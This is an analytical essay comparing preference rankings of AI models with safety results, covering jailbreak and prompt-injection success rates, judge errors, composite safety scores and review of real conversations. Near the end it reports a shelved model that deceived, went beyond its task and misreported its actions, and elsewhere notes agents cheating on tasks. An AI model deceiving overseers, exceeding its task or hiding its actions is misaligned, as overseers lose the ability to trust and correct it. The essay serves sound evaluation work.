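| Model | Preference strength | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
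| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The model clinicians liked most, GPT-OSS, had the highest rate of harmlessness failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second in preference, and clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS to it only 52% of the time. A hospital that chose Gemini 2.5 Flash instead would give up almost nothing in preference and, if these rates held for its own questions, would cut harmlessness failures by more than half.

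A rank correlation summarises the whole table. For n models it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If both rankings start from the best model, ρ is 1 when they have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. For preference and harmlessness failures, the squared differences add up to 267.5, so ρ is about 0.06. For accuracy failures it is 0.08. (A figure in the paper gives −0.64 for harmlessness, which doesn't match the paper's own table.)

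The correlation is near zero (ρ = 0.06), but 12 models are too few to show that the rankings are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.53 to 0.62, so fairly strong agreement and fairly strong disagreement are both possible. Leaving out GPT-OSS alone raises ρ to 0.38. The table does show that a model can rank first for preference and last for harmlessness, so a high preference ranking doesn't guarantee safety.

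### Different models, different patients

The clinicians didn't give every model the same questions, and some questions were much harder than others. Elhassan and colleagues call a response dangerous if it failed on harmlessness or accuracy.

| Specialty | Responses | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology, reading ECGs | 1,226 | 89.9% |
| Pathology | 1,360 | 38.2% |
| Diagnostics | 52 | 34.6% |
| Reproductive health | 2,084 | 3.6% |
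| Endocrinology | 218 | 0.5% |
| General surgery | 41 | 0.0% |

An ECG is a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and only models that accept images can read one. Suppose two models are equally good, but one is asked only about reproductive health, while 10% of the other's questions involve ECGs. At the rates above, the first would give dangerous answers 3.6% of the time and the second 12.2%.

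In the study, the near-zero correlation between preference and accuracy failures across all 12 models probably conceals two opposite patterns. Clinicians tested five of the models on ECGs, and all five had higher accuracy failure rates than any of the other seven. The more preferred models tended to make fewer accuracy errors among those five but more among the other seven, although each group is too small to prove much.

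The lowest failure rates are also uncertain. General surgery had no failures in 41 responses, but by the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. The two Llama models' perfect accuracy may also be based on very few ratings. For plain Llama 3.3, the confidence interval for accuracy is seven times as wide as the one for harmlessness, which suggests that accuracy had about one-fiftieth as many ratings.

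Failures of both kinds were also about 15 percentage points more common on longer cases, though the models refused or referred the patient onwards hardly more often. The failure rates in this comparison, 22% to 39%, are higher than most of those in the table by model, and the harmlessness rates are higher than any model's, so the comparison and the table must use different counting methods. Models plausibly do fail more often on longer cases, but the exact figures are doubtful.

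### How safe votes can add up to an unsafe ranking

Individual votes avoid the problem of different questions because each vote compares two answers to the same question. In 5,168 comparisons, the clinician had also rated both answers.

| Rating of the chosen answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the rejected answer | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

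Elhassan and colleagues add the last two rows and conclude that 46% of votes carried no positive signal about harmlessness. That is true, but a tie doesn't make a vote misleading, because a clinician can reasonably choose the clearer of two equally harmless answers. When the harmlessness ratings differed, she chose the safer answer 93% of the time, and when the accuracy ratings differed, she chose the more accurate one 97% of the time.

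Those percentages may overstate the agreement, since the same person voted and rated. Someone who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything. In a set of MOOVE judgments reported in *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), clinicians rated their chosen answer 0.76 points higher on harmlessness, 0.66 points higher on communication, and 1.05 points higher on relevance and completeness. The chosen answers may also have been better in all these ways. Having one group vote and another rate safety would show how much of the agreement is real.

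Even if voters nearly always choose the safer answer when two answers differ in safety, they can still rank the less safe model higher. Suppose clinicians compare models X and Y on 100 questions. On 90 of them, both answers are safe, and the clinicians prefer X because it writes more clearly. On the other ten, only X gives dangerous advice, and they prefer Y. X wins by 90 votes to 10, although none of its votes were for dangerous answers.

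The study suggests that style decides many votes. The preferred answers were longer on average. Elhassan and colleagues fitted models to predict votes and scored them on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model using only harmlessness and accuracy scored 0.55, while one using length, clarity and completeness scored 0.59. Using all the features together scored 0.73, so the two groups overlap heavily. Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features, but completeness can affect safety, as when an answer leaves out the symptom that means a patient should go to hospital.

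In MOOVE, whether an answer refused or told the patient to seek care predicted almost nothing about clinicians' votes (0.0002). This is compatible with the large refusal penalty on Arena, because only about 1.5% of MOOVE answers refused. Refusals could therefore decide few votes, even if clinicians strongly disliked them.

To address this, Elhassan and colleagues reverse any vote for an answer that the same clinician rated as less harmless or less accurate, then refit the ranking. Based on the figures above, this reverses at most about 6% of votes, yet it changed the order of several models. It wouldn't help with X and Y, where there are no contradictory votes to reverse, so only the failure rates would show that X is dangerous.

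### Arena ratings beside attack results

MOOVE's preference ranking doesn't match Arena's either. MOOVE's clinicians ranked GPT-OSS first and GPT-5 fourth, while Arena's text leaderboard had them 227th and 113th on 22 November 2026. Whether a preference ranking agrees with a safety ranking therefore depends on whose preferences it measures.

Gray Swan's hazard tracker is the closest match in time for attacks. It tests new models against jailbreaks from Gray Swan's public competitions and keeps its test items private. It also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The table gives its results for three models from November 2026.

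| Model | Place on Arena's text leaderboard | Chemical weapons jailbreaks | Biological weapons jailbreaks | Agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not in the top 15 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Not in the top 15 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |

Here the model ranked highest on Arena did worst on all three tests. The two GPT-6.2 models were only days old when Arena updated its list, so they may not have had enough votes yet. But no OpenAI model of any age was in the top 15. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of the 24 models to break in Gray Swan's competition that month, where 0.3% of attempts to break it succeeded. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest to break, at 11.4%, and ranked 149th on Arena, so in its case a low preference rank and weak defences went together.

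Preference and safety rankings agree more for an older set of models. Dziemian and colleagues measured hidden attacks on agents in the competition that also scored concealment, and four of the models they tested have clear counterparts on Arena's list. Arena ranks some of these four more than once, for different versions or settings.

| Model | Place on Arena's text leaderboard | Attempts that succeeded |
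|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47th and 54th | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76th and 81st | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95th | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 123rd to 142nd | 4.8% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the last two models. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those are at least this close to Arena's order, so a random ordering would match this closely one time in six.

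Neither table has enough models for a useful correlation. Detecting a true correlation of 0.6 with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 20 models, and detecting one of 0.4 takes about 47. Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests each cover 54 models, so matching them with Arena ratings from the same months could provide a large enough sample. Other safety rankings could be added, but FAR.AI's ranking by cost of attack covers only four models, and the new index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) also gives models credit for answering harmless requests.

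### What else could produce agreement

If a study of 50 models found a correlation, differences between developers might explain much of it. In the last table, the two Claude models have the best Arena ranks and the lowest attack rates. They share a developer and probably much of their safety training, so they aren't two independent pieces of evidence that popular models are secure.

Suppose one developer's models score 1500 and 1480 on Arena, with attack success rates of 1% and 0.5%. Another developer's models score 1450 and 1430, with rates of 6% and 5%. Across all four models, attacks tend to succeed less often on the ones users prefer. But within each developer's pair, attacks succeed more often on the preferred model, so the overall pattern would mislead a buyer who has already chosen a developer.

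Release date can have a similar effect. Newer models tend to have higher ratings, and their developers have had more time to train against known attacks. A sample that runs from 2023 to 2026 could therefore show strong agreement even if the ratings were useless for choosing among current models. Whether a model's weights are public may matter as well. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst on Gray Swan's tracker, and closed models hold all the top places on Arena's text leaderboard.

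General capability may also affect whether preference and safety rankings agree. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined dozens of models' results on capability tests into a single score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness, rose closely with capability, so developers could present general improvements as progress in safety. Human preference ratings also rose with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks was much less correlated with it. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that a preference score should agree better with a truthfulness test than with an attack test.

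Competitions with human attackers support the same conclusion. In the spring of 2025, Gray Swan (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to break agents built on 22 models. Participants tried to trigger 44 harmful behaviours, such as leaking private data, and succeeded about 62,000 times, or in 3.4% of attempts. The researchers found only a limited correlation between a model's resistance and its size, its capability or the amount of computation it used while answering. The weak correlation with science scores that Dziemian and colleagues found a year later is consistent with this. So even if people prefer more capable models, that preference alone is unlikely to make the best-liked models the most secure.

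### How noise hides agreement

Disagreement can be an illusion too, because random error in either score pushes a correlation towards zero. Statisticians call this attenuation. It depends on each score's reliability, the share of the variation between models that reflects real differences:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.40 on average.

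Those reliabilities are realistic for a comparison of leading models. In late November, the scores of Arena's top ten models had a standard deviation of 8.8 points. If their typical margin of error was ±6, the standard error was about 3.1 points and the reliability was 1 − 3.1²/8.8², or about 0.88. Attack tests are often less reliable. If the true attack success rates of ten models centre on 3% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and testers make 100 attempts on each model, sampling error has a standard deviation of 1.7 points. That is larger than the spread of the true rates, and the reliability is only 0.44. With 1,000 attempts per model, the reliability would be 0.89, and a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.53.

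The small number of models and the different questions they received explain the weak correlation in MOOVE much better than attenuation does. *Fully Open Meditron* reports an average agreement between clinicians of only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, or 0.54 when ties are left out. But each model's score averages many votes, which cancels most of the random variation. For attenuation to reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to 0.06, the product of the two reliabilities would have to be about 0.01, which is far too low for scores with such narrow margins.

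### When the judge makes mistakes

Attack tests have a further source of error, since somebody has to decide whether each attack worked. Usually a language model does this. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes it catches, and its specificity is the share of failures it correctly leaves unflagged. These determine the rate that testers see:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

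Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 99% specificity reports a 5% attack success rate. If it catches 65% of real successes, the true rate is 0.04/0.64, or about 6%. If it catches only 6% of them, the true rate is 0.04/0.05, or 80%. If specificity were 95% instead, false alarms alone could produce the reported 5%, even if the model never failed.

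The correction can't produce a precise estimate from a bad judge. With 1,000 attempts, an observed rate of 5% has a margin of error of about ±1.4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.64 increases that to a tolerable ±2.1 points, but dividing by 0.05 increases it to ±27 points, before allowing for any uncertainty about the judge's own error rates.

If the judge had the same error rates on every model, it would still rank the models correctly, as long as it flagged successful attacks more often than failed ones. But its error rates can differ between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Testers would measure a 60% success rate for one system and 46% for the other if, for instance, the judge caught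 90% of successes and wrongly flagged 30% of failures on the first system, but caught 76% and wrongly flagged 16% on the second. Checking the judge's overall accuracy on each system wouldn't reveal the problem.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges frequently mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer, but rarely made this error with other models. They also cite evidence that language models favour their own output, and that attack success rates vary with answer length, perhaps because judges make more mistakes at some lengths. Since voters often like longer answers, a judge whose errors depend on length could create or hide agreement between preference and safety rankings. Testers can look for these errors by having people check a sample of each model's answers separately.

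*Fully Open Meditron* found a related weakness in a model that judges answers by imitating MOOVE's clinicians. With ties excluded, the model agreed with the panel almost as well as a typical clinician did (0.49 compared with 0.54). But its harmlessness scores for the answers it chose and rejected differed by only 0.03 points on average, compared with 0.76 for the clinicians. A hospital that replaced its clinicians with this model might get a similar preference ranking but lose nearly all the information about harm.

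### Attack success rates that can't be compared

Attack success rates must be comparable with one another before they can be meaningfully correlated with votes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that they often aren't, and liken the problem to comparing survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on an old one. One study they examined reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established one on only 31%. But the study gave the new attack 392 answers per request to choose from and the established one a single answer.

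They also tested persistence alone by sending 160 supposedly harmful requests, unchanged, to a small Llama 2 model and sampling 50 answers to each at a setting that made the answers highly random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most had stayed below 60%. The two judges weren't identical, so the comparison is loose, but much of these methods' apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated tries.

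Many of those 160 requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities would clearly break the rules in one case, might in seven, and wouldn't in two. A model that sensibly answered all ten would have a 100% failure rate in that category. Users would probably like its answers too, so a list like this can make preference and safety look opposed when the only problem is the choice of requests.

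The kind of attack matters as much as the definition of harm. In tests by Cisco, which sells security products, single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% on GPT-5.4. When attackers could continue the conversation, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. A voter ranking that put the two models level would roughly match the single-message results but miss the twofold gap in longer conversations. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time in OpenAI's own tests of direct attacks written by an automated attacker, but 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often, when instructions were hidden in material that an agent reads.

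Developers also publish different safety figures. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies and found that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 against Gray Swan's attacks and in 129 browser environments of its own, while OpenAI had used an internal test of connections to other software. A buyer can't rank the two companies' models by comparing these results. Even results from the same organisation may not be comparable over time. Participants in Gray Swan's contest of November 2026 broke models in 2.8% of attempts, slightly below the 3.4% of 2025, but the models, goals and participants had all changed. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 November participants broke anything, so the average also depends on how many experts take part.

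A fixed list of attacks solves part of this problem, because every model faces the same prompts. But it favours models that the attacks weren't developed against. Zou reports that between 15% and 50% of the attacks from the 2025 contest also worked on other models. Suppose testers collect 100 attacks that reliably work on model A, then try them on model B, which is equally vulnerable, but to different attacks. At those rates, A would fail on all 100 and B on only 15 to 50, so B would look two to seven times as safe.

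A fixed list of attack prompts also understates what a determined attacker can do. She can try every prompt on it and then write new ones, so for any given goal her chance of success is at least as high as the list's. The gap is widest for a model whose developer has trained against the list. Such a model could resist every prompt on the list and still fail against the first attacker who rewords one. If developers who train hard against public lists also tune hardest for user votes, fixed lists would produce a correlation between preference and safety rankings that disappears when the attacker adapts.

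### What a correlation would let a buyer conclude

Suppose that a careful study did find a correlation of 0.6 between preference and resistance to attack. If both scores roughly follow bell curves, the chance that the better-liked of two randomly chosen models is also the more resistant is

1/2 + arcsin(correlation) / π

With the arcsine in radians, this comes to about 70%. A correlation of 0.4 gives 63%, and even 0.9 gives only 86%. A buyer who knew nothing else about two models could reasonably assume the more popular one was safer, but she would be wrong about three times in ten.

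Buyers rarely choose at random from the whole list, though. They compare a few leading models with similar ratings, and a correlation shrinks when the range is narrow. If r is the correlation across all models and u is the spread of ratings on the buyer's shortlist divided by the spread on the full list, the correlation on the shortlist is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the correlation across all models is 0.6 and a shortlist has a quarter of the full spread, the correlation within the shortlist is about 0.18. The better-liked of two shortlisted models is then more resistant to attack 56% of the time, only slightly better than chance. This assumes that the relationship is the same at the top of the list as further down. Gemini 4 Neon's results are a reason to doubt that, although results from one model aren't enough to settle it.

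The correlation could also weaken once people rely on it. If buyers began to treat Arena's ranking as evidence of security, a developer could earn their trust by improving only the answers that voters see. The copies of Cohere's model trained on Arena data improved greatly on Arena-style requests but not in academic knowledge, and a developer could probably raise a model's ranking in the same way without making it more secure.

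Agreement between rankings also doesn't show how much the models differ or how often they fail overall. In the 2025 contest, attackers broke every agent, including the most resistant one. If a bank had picked the top agent from a voter ranking that perfectly matched the contest's results, it would have chosen the most resistant agent, but attackers could still have broken it.

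## How to combine satisfaction and attack results

Popularity is weak evidence of security, so a careful buyer looks at both satisfaction and attack results, and sometimes they favour different models. Suppose a company is choosing a model for customer service. In trials, users gave model X a thumbs up 95% of the time, and it resisted 85% of attacks. Model Y got 84% thumbs up and resisted 95% of attacks. (Resistance here is 100% minus the attack success rate.)

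The company could average the two scores, exclude any model below a minimum resistance, or estimate how much harm each model's failures would do.

| Rule | Model X | Model Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 90.0 | 89.5 | X |
| Resistance of at least 90, then the higher satisfaction | Excluded | Allowed | Y |
| Expected harm, set against satisfaction | 15% of attacks succeed | 5% of attacks succeed | Depends on how common attacks are and what each success costs |

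### What an average assumes

X leads by half a point on the average, and a small change in the weights reverses that. If satisfaction has weight w and resistance has weight 1 − w, the scores are

X: 95w + 85(1 − w) = 85 + 10w

Y: 84w + 95(1 − w) = 95 − 11w

The combined scores of X and Y are equal when w is 10/21, or about 0.48. A company that gives satisfaction a weight of 50% will choose X, and one that gives it 47% will choose Y. It would be hard to justify choosing one of these weights over the other.

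Analysts also often rescale each measure so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1, which means that adding a model nobody would buy can decide whether X or Y ranks higher. With only X and Y on the list, each averages 0.5. If the company adds a model that scores 60 on satisfaction and 85 on resistance, Y beats X by 0.84 to 0.50. If it instead adds one that scores 84 on satisfaction and 50 on resistance, X beats Y by 0.89 to 0.50.

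An average also lets a high score offset a low one. A model with 99 for satisfaction and 50 for resistance averages 74.5, which beats a model with 72 for both. The same thing happens within safety scores. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, described in the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, averages six tests of high-risk behaviour, where lower scores are safer. A model that scored 60 on one test and 0 on the other five would get 10 overall, the same as a model that scored 10 on all six.

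Other kinds of mean lower the score more when one result is weak. HiveTrace, which ranks filters for harmful requests, uses a harmonic mean within each group of tests and a geometric mean across groups. For the model with scores of 99 and 50, the harmonic mean is 66.4 and the geometric mean is 70.4, so the balanced model scores higher on both. A harmonic mean can still be well above the weakest result. For example, four results of 95, 95, 95 and 20 have a harmonic mean of 49, more than twice the weakest result, so HiveTrace overstates the effect when it describes the weakest test as defining the group's score. Neither mean changes the choice between X and Y, because both models are fairly balanced.

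### Why a threshold needs a margin for error

With a threshold, no amount of satisfaction can make up for poor resistance. But the company only has an estimate of each model's resistance, and the estimate may be too high by chance.

A model with a true resistance rate of 88% has a 44% chance of passing a 50-attack test that requires it to resist at least 90%. If the developer can run the test three times and submit the best result, the chance rises to 82%. The company can prevent most of these mistakes by applying the threshold to a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true resistance rate probably exceeds. To pass on a 95% bound, a model tested on 50 attacks can fail at most once, and the 88% model has about a 1% chance of doing that.

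The bound also excludes some good models when the test is small. A model that really resists 95% of attacks would pass the 50-attack test only 28% of the time. Here is what happens to Y's score with larger tests:

| Attacks tested | Attacks resisted | Lower 95% bound on resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 89.8% |
| 200 | 190 | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 93.7% |

Y narrowly misses the threshold after 100 attacks and passes after 200. I think this is an advantage of the rule, because it gives a developer with a secure model a reason to run a larger test, whereas a threshold on the raw score gives a developer with an insecure model a reason to run a smaller test. The bound still accounts only for chance variation, not for jailbreaks that the testers didn't try.

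Any threshold still treats nearly equal models very differently. If the threshold is 90%, a model with a bound of 89.9% fails and one with 90.1% passes, even if users like the first far better. The threshold also means little until the company states how many tries each attacker gets. The team should set the threshold before it sees the results, because a team that wants to buy X can otherwise argue for lowering it to 80%.

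One way to set a standard for attack results is to look at what other developers already achieve. FAR.AI did this for the standard that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presents as a minimum for the whole industry. A standard set this way is realistic, but common practice may still be too weak for a particular use.

### Putting a price on failures

An expected-harm estimate takes the traffic-mix formula and multiplies each term by the severity of the failure:

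expected harm per conversation = sum over types of (share of traffic × failure rate × severity)

Suppose the company has a million conversations a month, 0.1% of them are attacks, and each successful attack costs $500. X would lose $75,000 a month (150 successful attacks at $500 each), and Y would lose $25,000. X would lose $50,000 more but satisfy users in about 110,000 more conversations, so it is the better choice only if satisfying the user in a conversation is worth more than about 45 cents.

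The company can also turn the question round and ask how costly a successful attack has to be before Y is the better choice. If a satisfied conversation is worth 10 cents, the answers are:

| Attacks as a share of traffic | Loss per successful attack at which Y becomes the better choice |
|---|---|
| 1% | $11 |
| 0.1% | $110 |
| 0.01% | $1,100 |
| 0.001% | $11,000 |

An equal-weight average treats one point of satisfaction as worth one point of attack resistance. If a satisfied conversation is worth 10 cents and 0.1% of conversations are attacks, this implies that a successful attack costs $100. If it costs $10,000 instead, satisfaction should have a weight of about 1%.

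The company can use the same figures to set a threshold. If it can tolerate losses of $40,000 a month, it can allow 80 of 1,000 attacks to succeed, so it needs to resist 92% of them. If attacks double, it needs to resist 96%. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, but its accuracy still depends on the guesses used to calculate it.

The number of attacks is usually the least reliable of those guesses, because attackers respond to which model is chosen. If attackers learn that X is easy to break, more of them will attack it. Repeated attempts also change the comparison. With 20 independent attempts at the same odds, an attacker would break X 96% of the time and Y 64% of the time. With 100 attempts, she would almost certainly break both, so Y would have little advantage.

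Some harms also have no agreed monetary value, or fall on people who never accepted the risk. For those harms, and for losses large enough to ruin the company, a threshold is the better rule, even if where to set it is debatable. Expected harm works better for frequent losses with known costs, such as wrongly issued refunds. A company can use both by first excluding models that fail the threshold for severe harms, then comparing the rest on ordinary losses and satisfaction.

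### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Organizations that publish safety scores face the same choices. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with 56 models. The index combines five evaluations, four of which are versions of public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench). The firm built the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether a model's refusals hold up against common attack techniques.

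The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. It gives refusals more weight because of the kind of harm involved. Artificial Analysis included only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgment or context.

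To see what such a score can hide, suppose refusals count exactly twice as much as answers in an ordinary weighted average.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 98% | 80% | 92 |
| Permissive | 90% | 96% | 92 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Mediocre | 60% | 80% | 67 |

The cautious and permissive models get the same combined score, even though the permissive one complies with five times as many harmful requests and the cautious one refuses five times as many harmless ones. A hospital and a children's homework site might reasonably choose differently. The model that refuses everything also ties with the mediocre one. A harmonic mean would give the model that refuses everything a zero, but the cautious and permissive models would still have close scores. Buyers therefore need both rates as well as the combined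 score.

The index covers only part of what a satisfaction score measures. It gives a model credit for answering a harmless request even if users would find the answer slow, muddled or wrong. It also doesn't cover the customer-service company's main worry, because it currently leaves out harms such as data privacy and malicious tool calls.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. This fairly tests what a motivated person could get from each model, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. A bank that runs an open model behind its own filter may get better protection than the model's score reflects, so it has to test the whole system.

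NVIDIA and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks that accompanies the index, with support from Cisco, Gray Swan and more than twenty other organisations. Some of these companies make models and others sell protection for them. They know the subject well, but they have an interest in which risks the list includes.

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) combined five safety benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. One was XSTest, which pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now lists results for 81 models on the test's 450 items and marks the test as saturated. A saturated test adds little to a composite because most leading models get similar scores on it.

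There is also statistical evidence against reducing safety to one number. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. They used item response theory, a method exam designers use to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. Three factors explained most of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A single average mixes the three, so two models can get the same score for different reasons.

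With the same method, about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score on several benchmarks, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. This is useful for monitoring a model that its developer may change without notice. But such a short test can't rule out rare failures. Even if a model passes all ten questions, its failure rate could be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence bound.

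Some publishers avoid a combined score. Gray Swan reports each hazard separately and specifies the attacker's effort, for example by giving the chance of a break within one attempt. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) lists a security score beside each model's average performance. In August, Claude Fable 5 scored 98.01 for security and 59.90% for performance. F5 sells security products, so it has an interest in drawing attention to weak models, but buyers can still weight the two scores themselves.

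### Voting on attacks

TSArena, short for The Safety Arena, asks visitors to vote blind on which of two models handled an adversarial request better. The requests cover 12 categories, including jailbreaks, medical misinformation, fraud and privacy.

This removes two of the problems with ordinary votes. Every request tests safety, so votes on everyday chat no longer outnumber the votes on safety. The voter also didn't write the request, so she has nothing to gain from a harmful answer.

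The site is still very small. It had 500 battles when its makers announced it, or about 42 per category. If it included just one model from each of the six developers they name, each pair of models would have about 33 battles. With 33 battles, a win rate of 50% has a margin of error of 17 percentage points. Each model's rating would have a margin of error of roughly 53 points, compared with 10 or less for the leading models on Arena.

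More votes would fix that, but a model could still top the ranking by being only slightly less harmful than its rivals. TSArena could also ask voters whether each answer was acceptable, to get a failure rate as well as a ranking. Its makers acknowledge that voters may reward refusals that merely sound confident, and that the site has no panel of experts. I would use TSArena to learn which refusals people think are handled well, and an attack test to learn whether models still refuse under attack.

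### Reviewing real conversations

Even with attack tests and ratings, a company won't know how often failures happen in its own traffic unless it reads conversations. Suppose a million conversations contain 100 failures. If reviewers read 2,000 conversations at random, there is an 82% chance they will find no failures.

A classifier, a program that sorts conversations into suspicious and ordinary ones, makes the search much easier. Suppose it flags 10,000 conversations that include 90 of the 100 failures. Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged conversations is a failure, but reviewers who read 1,000 of them will find about nine.

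A good review also samples what the classifier didn't flag. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, because it divides the population into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. The estimate for the whole is

estimated failures = 10,000 × (failure rate among flagged conversations read) + 990,000 × (failure rate among unflagged conversations read)

If reviewers read 1,000 from each group and find nine failures in one and none in the other, the estimate is 90. That is close to the truth, but the uncertainty is large and lopsided.

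| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Failures found | Failures the group could contain (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 41 to 170 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | up to about 2,960 |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations. Reading every flagged conversation would remove the uncertainty in the first row but not the second. Reviewers would have to read about 30,000 unflagged conversations and find no failures to bring that group's upper limit down to 100. The estimate is also unstable, because there is about a 1% chance that the 1,000 unflagged conversations include a failure, and a single failure would add 990 to the estimated total.

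A company's reviewers should therefore read flagged conversations if the goal is to find and fix failures, but they have to spend most of their time on ordinary, unflagged ones to show that failures are rare.

Attack results can help estimate how many failures the classifier misses. The company can run the classifier on attacks that succeeded in its own tests. If it flags 450 of 500, it catches about 90% of them, and 90 confirmed failures in real traffic suggest a total of 90/0.9, or 100. This estimate may be too low, because real attackers may use methods the testers didn't try. If the classifier catches only 30% of real failures, the same 90 cases would mean 300 in total.

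User complaints give another check, through a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, catch a second batch, and see how many in it already have marks. Here the classifier makes the first catch and complaints make the second. Suppose full reviews confirm 90 failures among flagged conversations and 20 among those that users complained about, with 18 failures in both groups. The estimated total is

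90 × 20 / 18 = 100

The method assumes that users are no more likely to complain about failures the classifier catches than about those it misses. This is doubtful, because obvious failures are easy for both users and the classifier to spot. If all 20 complaints were about flagged conversations, the estimate would fall to 90 and leave out the hidden failures. A leaked email that neither the user nor the classifier noticed can't be counted.

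Monitoring starts after release, so it can't replace testing beforehand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents it as one layer alongside isolated test environments, alignment tests, and safeguards that block harmful use. Still, only reviewed conversations show a company the user's rating, the model's actions, and a judgment of safety for the same event. If most confirmed failures have a thumbs up, the company knows not to rely on ratings to find more.

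### When OpenAI shelved a stronger model

Developers face a similar conflict when they decide whether to release a model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model looked like a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

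*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond its task. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the model didn't tell people about some of the actions it had or hadn't taken.

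These accounts concern capability and alignment tests, so they don't show that users preferred the model. But users might well have preferred it, since they rarely see what an agent did before it reported success. A jailbreak test might also have missed the problem, because a model can exceed its instructions without being attacked. A company whose only threshold is for resistance to attack could approve such a model, so it also needs separate thresholds for deception and unauthorised actions.

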